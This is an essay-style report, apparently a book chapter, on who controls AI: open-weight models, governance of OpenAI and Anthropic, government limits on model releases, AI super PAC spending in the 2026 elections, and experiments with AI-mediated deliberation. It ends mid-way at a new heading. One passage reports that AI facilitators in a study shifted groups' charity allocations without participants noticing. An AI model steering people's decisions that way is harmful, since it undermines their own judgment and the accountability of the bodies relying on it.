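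How much this matters depends on the task. If 200 hours are enough to find the errors in a planning application, the company gains little from having millions more, and cheap AI does help the tenants. But in a contest for voters' attention or a race to develop a product, success depends on doing more than the other side or finishing first. Races are also where it matters most that open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. A small firm can write contracts with a model that is a few months old, but it will struggle to develop a new drug before a rival that has the latest one.

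The supply of open-weight models also depends on the companies that train them. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, but its developer can keep the next one closed, and the released model will lose value as better ones appear.

The railway comparison also has a weakness. Farmers and merchants gained from cheap transport because they had goods to ship, and workers often gained because growing businesses needed to hire them. Most people mainly have their own work to sell, and AI could make that work less valuable by doing it more cheaply. The founder who no longer needs to hire anyone would keep her whole company, but the people she would have hired would need another source of income. Cheap AI would spread income widely if human work continued to complement it, and Trammell and Patel's argument also depends on whether it does.

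Using an AI model gives a person no claim on the profits of the company that made it. Someone who runs an open-weight model gains some control, since she can modify her copy and use it as she likes. But she has no vote on which models the company trains next, whom it sells them to, or how it uses its data centres.

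## Who controls the AI companies

Shareholders in an AI company often have no more say over its models than its customers do. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It warned in its filing that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A few founders, a small trust and a charitable foundation hold most of the formal power over the leading American AI companies. In 2026 the federal government also began to influence when these companies could release their models.

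### How a minority of shares can carry most of the votes

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as mergers. Anyone who can elect most of the board therefore has final formal authority over the company.

If every share carries one vote, a founder who wants half the votes has to own half the shares. Dual-class stock removes that requirement by giving some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 150 of a company's 1,000 shares, with ten votes each, and investors own the other 850, with one vote each.

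founder's part of the vote = (150 × 10) ÷ (150 × 10 + 850) = 1,500 ÷ 2,350 = 64%

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, she needs only a little over one eleventh of the shares to have a majority of the votes. A founder who owns 15% of the company can therefore fill every seat on the board, because each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes.

She can still lose control if the company needs to raise a lot of money. If it sells 1,000 new one-vote shares to pay for a data centre, investors will have 1,850 votes and her voting power will fall to 45%.

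Dual-class stock has become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That doesn't show that founder control helps, since the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on it.

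### Founders at Meta, Google and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, have together held just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, in recent years. Neither has run the company since 2019, and they have to vote together to control it, so power there depends a little less on one person than at Meta.

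Elon Musk's control of SpaceX is firmer than either. SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and filed in May to sell shares to the public. investingLive (2026) reported that Musk then had 85.1% of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Holders of the ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board by themselves, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so Musk could keep control of the board even if new share sales cut his part of the total vote below half.

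Overseers of pension funds objected in a letter described by Fortune (2026), which put Musk's stake at 42% of the company. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it. In 2024 Musk said he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

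### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about AI safety.

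The directors had formal power, but the staff and investors had more power in practice. If AI systems take over more of the staff's work, only the investors would keep that influence.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the stock, while Microsoft received 27% and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). But the Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before agreeing not to oppose the change.

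According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the restructuring also bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan but still contrary to its charitable mission.

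Normally, though, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. The committee would have to be willing to overrule him, and outsiders do not know whether it ever has.

The Foundation's independence is also in doubt because nine of its 11 directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the company's directors, most of the voters would be those same directors. The two Foundation directors not on the company's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The agreement with California required OpenAI to add one such director within a year.

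These directors also oversee a large fortune. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its OpenAI holdings. Most of that wealth was stock rather than cash, but its value gives the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI to make money.

Delaware law normally requires a company's board to approve changes to its charter, and the Foundation chooses OpenAI's board. The two attorneys general can also hold OpenAI to its agreements. They are the only elected officials with a formal role here, and each answers only to voters in their own state.

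### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, now four of seven | No |
| Co-founders jointly (Class F) | 50.1% of the vote on the other directors and on general matters | No |
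| Public, founders and other ordinary shareholders (Class A) | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| Employees other than the co-founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders own roughly a tenth of the company's stock, going by the share counts in Lichtenberg's article, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. Those gifts wouldn't reduce their 50.1%, which comes from a single share held by a company they own together. Selling new stock can't dilute the 50.1% either, though it could dilute the founder's stake in the example above. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

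The trust is supposed to protect Anthropic's mission from commercial pressure. When Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the original plan, the trust was to elect one of five directors, rising over time to three. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. In October 2026 there were four:

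- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, was due to sit on that committee. Notice gives the company's leadership a chance to object to a person who would help oversee the company, but not a veto.

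The trust's main power is to choose and remove directors. It has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

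Anthropic's records show that the trust did not always use its right to a majority on the company's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May and was still empty in early October. This left the trust with three of the six directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

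Much else about the trust was secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. No public record exists of the trust stopping a release. The trustees may have settled any objections in private or had none.

It is also unclear how secure the trust is. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. But Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees sided with the chief executive.

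### What the 2026 listings changed

Anthropic's stock-market listing reduced investors' formal power. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and a group of investors elected a third. Now the founders decide all three seats through their special share.

Anthropic raised about $117 billion, after fees, from its listing and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. The private buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and none of them received general voting rights. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, also without general voting rights.

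These companies have other sources of influence. Several sell Anthropic chips or computing power, and some suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw financing or what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner stresses that this doesn't show any supplier has used its contracts to apply pressure. SpaceX has a computing contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic therefore relies partly on a company that Musk controls and that owns one of Anthropic's competitors.

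Ordinary investors have less influence, but they can still refuse to buy more stock. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. If it has to raise more money, it will need investors to think well of its decisions.

### Who can replace the people in charge

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Their part of the stock | Who can replace them |
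|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | Nobody, while he keeps enough votes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | A minority | Nobody, while they keep enough votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | About 42% | Nobody, while he keeps most ten-vote shares |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | The Foundation's own directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | The trustees themselves |

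OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat limited investors' control over their boards, but neither gives citizens a vote. Unlike employees at large German companies, their employees don't elect part of the board. As public benefit corporations, both companies must consider the people their work affects, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue them for failing to do so. If the company is listed, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

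Unelected trustees might still serve the public better than shareholders would. Democracies give some decisions to judges and central bankers for similar reasons. But a president nominated Bernanke to run the Federal Reserve, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress could change the law he worked under. No elected body helped choose him as a trustee of Anthropic. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

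Outsiders can learn from corporate documents that a company is open to elite capture, because a small group picks its own successors or cannot be removed. To learn whether that group is pursuing its own ends, they would also need to know about decisions in which the public interest conflicted with the company's, and companies make most of those decisions in private.

### The government and model releases

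In June 2026 the federal government kept a leading model off the market, which no trust or foundation is publicly known to have done. Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for most of the month because of the first US export controls on an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Late that month OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval.

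Lutnick's department administers most export controls, and Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI agreed to wait, so Altman could see what might happen if he refused.

One reading is that this was democratic oversight. Voters elect the president and can vote for someone else, but they cannot remove Musk or the trustees. A dangerous model could harm people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and a government can reasonably act for them. Congress also gave the executive its power over exports.

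The other reading is that the interventions moved power from a few companies to a few officials. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review. The government's process for examining new models was also secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by an advocacy group and sent to President Trump in September, asked him to publish the voluntary framework that supported a June executive order. While the framework was unpublished, citizens could not check whether the government had applied the same standard to both companies.

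A government can have its own reasons to favour or punish an AI company. In May, eight companies agreed to put their AI on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had refused to remove protections from its technology, despite pressure to do so. That dispute doesn't show that the export controls were a punishment, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel. There have also been talks about a federal stake in OpenAI, and a government that owned shares might enforce safety rules less strictly to protect their value.

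In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

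Outside auditors could find problems that a board had missed or ignored. If they report publicly, voters and Congress could use their findings to judge both the companies and the government. If they report only to the companies and the White House, the accord will give the executive branch more information and leverage while the public learns very little.

Because a few companies make the most capable American models, a president can influence the whole industry by dealing with a handful of executives. That makes it easier both to stop a dangerous release and to demand favours. The companies also influence the government, partly because they and their owners can pay for election campaigns.

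## AI money and voters in the 2026 US elections

AI executives and investors spent more on the 2026 midterm elections than on any earlier ones, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

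The midterms are an early but rough test of whether AI wealth buys political power. Donors chose where to spend, and the political climate that gave Democrats control of Congress would have hurt Republican candidates no matter who paid for their ads.

### The two networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, started in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants Congress to pass a national AI law that would override stricter state laws. It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, so that it has allies whichever party wins.

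Public First launched a few months later to oppose it, and also has one committee for each party. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to elections. The grant may still help campaigns, because funding public education can free other donors' money for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super PACs $1 million, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $2.2 million from other Anthropic employees.

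Nobody outside the networks can say exactly how much money they had. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed found only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. Each network has an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

The two sides' policies are closer than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, would accept a comprehensive federal law that overrides state laws. Leading the Future objected to an earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act but supported the final one, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

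### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group builds up an enormous fund, spends some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and uses the rest to punish candidates who want stricter AI rules. Other politicians can see the fund and may decide to avoid the subject.

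The ads don't have to mention the industry. Fortune (2024) noted that crypto super PACs avoided the word "crypto" in their 2024 ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission did much the same in an ad for Chris Gober, who went on to win the Republican nomination for a congressional seat in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI.

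Fairshake seemed to get results. CNBC puts its 2024 spending at $200 million, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat that year, and Fairshake took credit. But Brown ran again in 2026 and won, even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

### New York's 12th District

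The most expensive fight over AI took place in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

Published totals for the race range from $21 million to over $40 million because they cover different groups. Sledge counted only the two main networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also included other AI super PACs, and Sataua reported all outside money.

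| What the total includes | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Public First | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| All AI super PACs | $27 million | Rogelberg |
| All outside groups, whatever their interest | Over $40 million | Sataua |

The counts all put spending against Bores at a little over $8 million, but they differ on spending in support of him. Citation Needed counts $13.2 million in support from Public First's Democratic committee, and adding the spending against him gives almost exactly Sledge's total. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also lists two pro-safety committees outside that network, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Including them brings AI money for Bores to nearly $19 million and the total to $27 million. The widest count also includes money from people with no AI company to protect, such as former mayor Michael Bloomberg's $10 million in support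 of Lasher. Sataua's figure of about $15 million for Public First alone is harder to reconcile with the others, but it may include an allied committee.

Bores lost even though AI super PACs spent more than twice as much for him as against him. The result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future either, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres. On election night he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

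The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But the $19 million spent to promote Bores could also explain much of his rise.

### After the primaries

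The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million available. Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped.

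South Carolina shows why they might have worried. Leading the Future's committees spent more there than on any other competitive general election, backing the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Sataua put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million.

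It is hard to know how much of that defeat was about AI. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI super PACs spent little or nothing, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In the same environment, Public First spent over $850,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican in Florida's 25th District, who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed.

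In early October, before the November results were known, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

By then the network was also losing donors. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it reported no new donations between July and September, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The employees had this influence partly because OpenAI needed them, as in 2023, when they helped bring Altman back.

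### Why high win rates prove little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and one had lost. Public First's candidates had won every race except the one in New York. These records are less impressive than they sound because AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

Fairshake's record in 2026 shows how this inflates a win rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Suppose its money had no effect at all and the competitive races were coin tosses. It could then expect to win

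74 + (18 ÷ 2) = 83 of 92 races, or 90%.

It actually won 84 races, or 91%. About half of its spending still went to losing candidates, because competitive races cost far more than safe ones.

Crypto and AI super PACs also did better by races than by dollars in the primaries. According to White's *Election results*, they achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their primary money was spent on the winning side. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that AI and crypto groups spent that money in March and mostly lost.

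### What research finds about campaign spending

Candidates who spend more tend to win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners, so spending and winning would be correlated even if ads changed nobody's mind. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which removes the effect of one candidate being more appealing than the other. He found that extra spending made very little difference to the result, whoever spent it.

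Experiments also suggest that contacting voters does little to change their choice in general elections. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit rarely changes that.

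Money probably matters more when voters have less information. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries, where party labels cannot help voters choose, and in ballot measures. In a 2022 study, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising wins votes and has much larger effects in lower-profile elections than in presidential ones.

On this evidence, AI donors were right to concentrate on primaries, and Gober's race in Texas is closer than Graham's in South Carolina to the conditions in which campaign spending is effective. But even a primary can attract so much attention that more ads achieve little. Super PACs spent $46 million on New York City's 2025 primary, and most of those that spent heavily in competitive races failed, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). The report does not estimate how the candidates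 would have done without the money.

### The data-centre votes

On the day of the midterms, voters chose to restrict data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CNBC counted measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. Capital B reported that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes are better evidence that citizens can beat AI companies than the congressional races are, because people were voting on the industry's plans rather than on a candidate with views on dozens of subjects. Voters made the decision themselves, so the companies had no politician to win over afterwards. People also notice a large building and a higher electricity bill, though few voters name AI in general as a top concern.

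The 41 places were not a random sample, though, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. If one town refuses a data centre, the company can try another. The votes affected where companies may build but gave residents no ownership of AI or control over it. Voters may be less willing to target owners' wealth directly. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that California's proposed wealth tax was trailing in the count on November 4.

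### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Leading the Future's main goal was federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on AI. President Trump gave the industry part of what it wanted without Congress in December 2025, when he signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them (Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach*, 2026).

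An executive order can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws. CNBC reported in July that Republicans in Congress had tried several times to pass pre-emption and failed. States kept legislating. Illinois adopted a law in July requiring independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Paypers reported in November that New York had opened registration for companies covered by the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

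So the AI industry's spending had not won it pre-emption, the policy it most wanted, but voters were only part of the reason. Blocking a change is easier than making one, and this time the industry needed a new law. Public First and many state politicians were also fighting pre-emption. A stalemate in Congress suits companies that want to avoid strict federal rules, even if it leaves them with state laws they dislike.

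### Influence that election results miss

Super PACs can gain influence even when their candidates lose. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, or about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress. That could be a bargain if it made even a few of them drop a bill.

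This kind of silence is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that politicians were too nervous to introduce. In *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, Wilkins quotes a warning that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". But plenty of candidates did speak. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October and won Michigan's Senate race. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs, and won his June race for the state Senate. White thinks Brown's victory in Ohio gives politicians less reason to fear Fairshake, and the same is probably true of its imitators.

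Donations to safe candidates may buy access instead. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, all of whom were donors, but told only some of the offices that the members had donated. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew. Access could explain why Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, even though the group is trying to elect opponents of regulation.

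Important bargaining also happens after a bill passes. Before signing the RAISE Act, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. The industry got a milder law without having to defeat any candidates, though this doesn't prove that campaign money influenced Hochul.

The congressional totals also leave out state elections, even though states have passed the laws that Leading the Future wants to override. The group funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports another $65 million from Meta for state races.

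All these sums are small compared with the fortunes behind them. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on Congress is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised from selling shares in November. Owners could afford to spend many times more, though research on advertising suggests that they would get much less for each extra dollar in a well-publicised general election than in an obscure primary.

The owners also spent against each other, which gave candidates who favoured regulation a rich ally, although critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. If the donors behind both networks had wanted the same law, Bores would have faced $8 million of attacks with far less money to respond.

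## Experiments on AI and citizens' voice

Campaign donors pay for advertising, staff and access to politicians, and AI could make persuasion and political advice much cheaper for everyone. Researchers have tested whether AI can help citizens reach agreement, take part in consultations and write to officials, and whether companies could use it to change citizens' minds.

These experiments measure three things: whether people can form a view of a decision, whether the government listens to them, and whether it changes the decision. A resident who opposes closing a library could have an excellent AI adviser and a polite reply from every councillor, and the council could still close it. Most of the evidence concerns forming a view or being heard.

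### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes statements for divided groups to agree on. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

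1. Each member writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model uses the opinions to produce many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank those statements, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election.
4. The members see the leading statements and rank them for themselves.
5. Each member writes a private criticism of the winner. The system uses these to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
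6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The counting method stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members want to keep the voting age at 18, and the system has produced three nearly identical statements saying so. If each member could pick only one statement, the three might each pick a different one, and a statement backed by the other two members could win with two votes. Full rankings avoid this because the three members rank all three of their statements above that one.

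Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering a bonus for the statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over non-professional mediators. The system's bigger advantage is that it takes seconds rather than minutes and could in principle process hundreds of opinions.

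Criticism improved the statements. In other groups, members preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time. Minority opinions made up 29% of all opinions. Their weight was also 29% in the first statements and rose to 36% after revision.

Groups also ended up less divided. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the cause may be private mediation rather than anything special about AI.

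Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, and since this was an experiment, no public body had to act on their conclusions.

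The researchers also chose the questions. Dahl's imaginary committee of property holders could have used the Habermas Machine and still kept control, by asking residents to agree on the library's opening hours but never asking whether the library should close.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. A landlord and a tenant might both endorse a statement that housing should be fair and affordable without settling what the rent should be. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that large groups might get short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results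 in two further rounds. This is meant to let people check the statements at each stage, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### Facilitators that steer

In another Google DeepMind experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. The groups discussed the money in five-minute live chats, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Their choices determined where the money went, and groups that agreed more had more influence.

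The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly saying that it made the discussion more inclusive. Participation, however, remained as unequal as before. Parisi and colleagues also found that facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and that people trusted the process more in the same conditions where this happened. A shift of that size in a $10 million city budget would move $550,000.

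People can therefore feel more included without having more influence, and surveys asking whether participants felt heard are weak evidence that anyone listened. The steering also matters for who holds power, because a company supplying facilitators to thousands of councils could affect their decisions without lobbying any of them. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and nobody designed these facilitators to favour a charity.

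*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans that found they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI-facilitated assembly on AI policy could therefore lose many of the people with the strongest objections before it began.

### Polis and AI-supported assemblies in Taiwan

Taiwan has used such tools in lawmaking. One is Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's, but cannot reply. Software then groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that several groups support. According to the Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations first used it in August 2015, to discuss how to regulate the taxi company Uber.

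Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, says that vTaiwan led to half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules on Uber. But vTaiwan could only advise the government. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger services from T$150,000 to T$25 million, or about $780,000, according to *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune. Taxi drivers had also protested against Uber, so it is hard to know how much the votes on Polis contributed. Polis's results also depend on more than votes. *Sorting a Public?* examines how the algorithm, the moderators and the comments each affected the outcome of a vTaiwan consultation.

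In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned an assembly on harmful AI-generated content, including fraudulent advertisements. The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, according to Participedia, a database of public participation. The assembly met online on March 23, with 447 people in 44 groups on a platform from Stanford University. According to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, the same platform has run discussions about antibiotic resistance in six countries, where it managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude.

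Tang says that AI only facilitated the discussions, and that participants had to persuade the other people at their table before an idea could advance. Tang also reports that more than 85% of participants were happy with the final proposals and the rest could live with them. A law regulating the advertisements followed within months, and according to official figures, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% through 2025.

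This is some of the best evidence that an AI-supported assembly helped change a decision, but it comes mostly from an official who championed the process. The legislature was free to ignore the assembly, and the ministry might have proposed much the same law without it. Fewer than 1% of the people texted gave a valid response. Tang says the participants were statistically the same as the wider population, but Participedia reports that 12 of the 44 groups included digital practitioners.

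### Collective Constitutional AI

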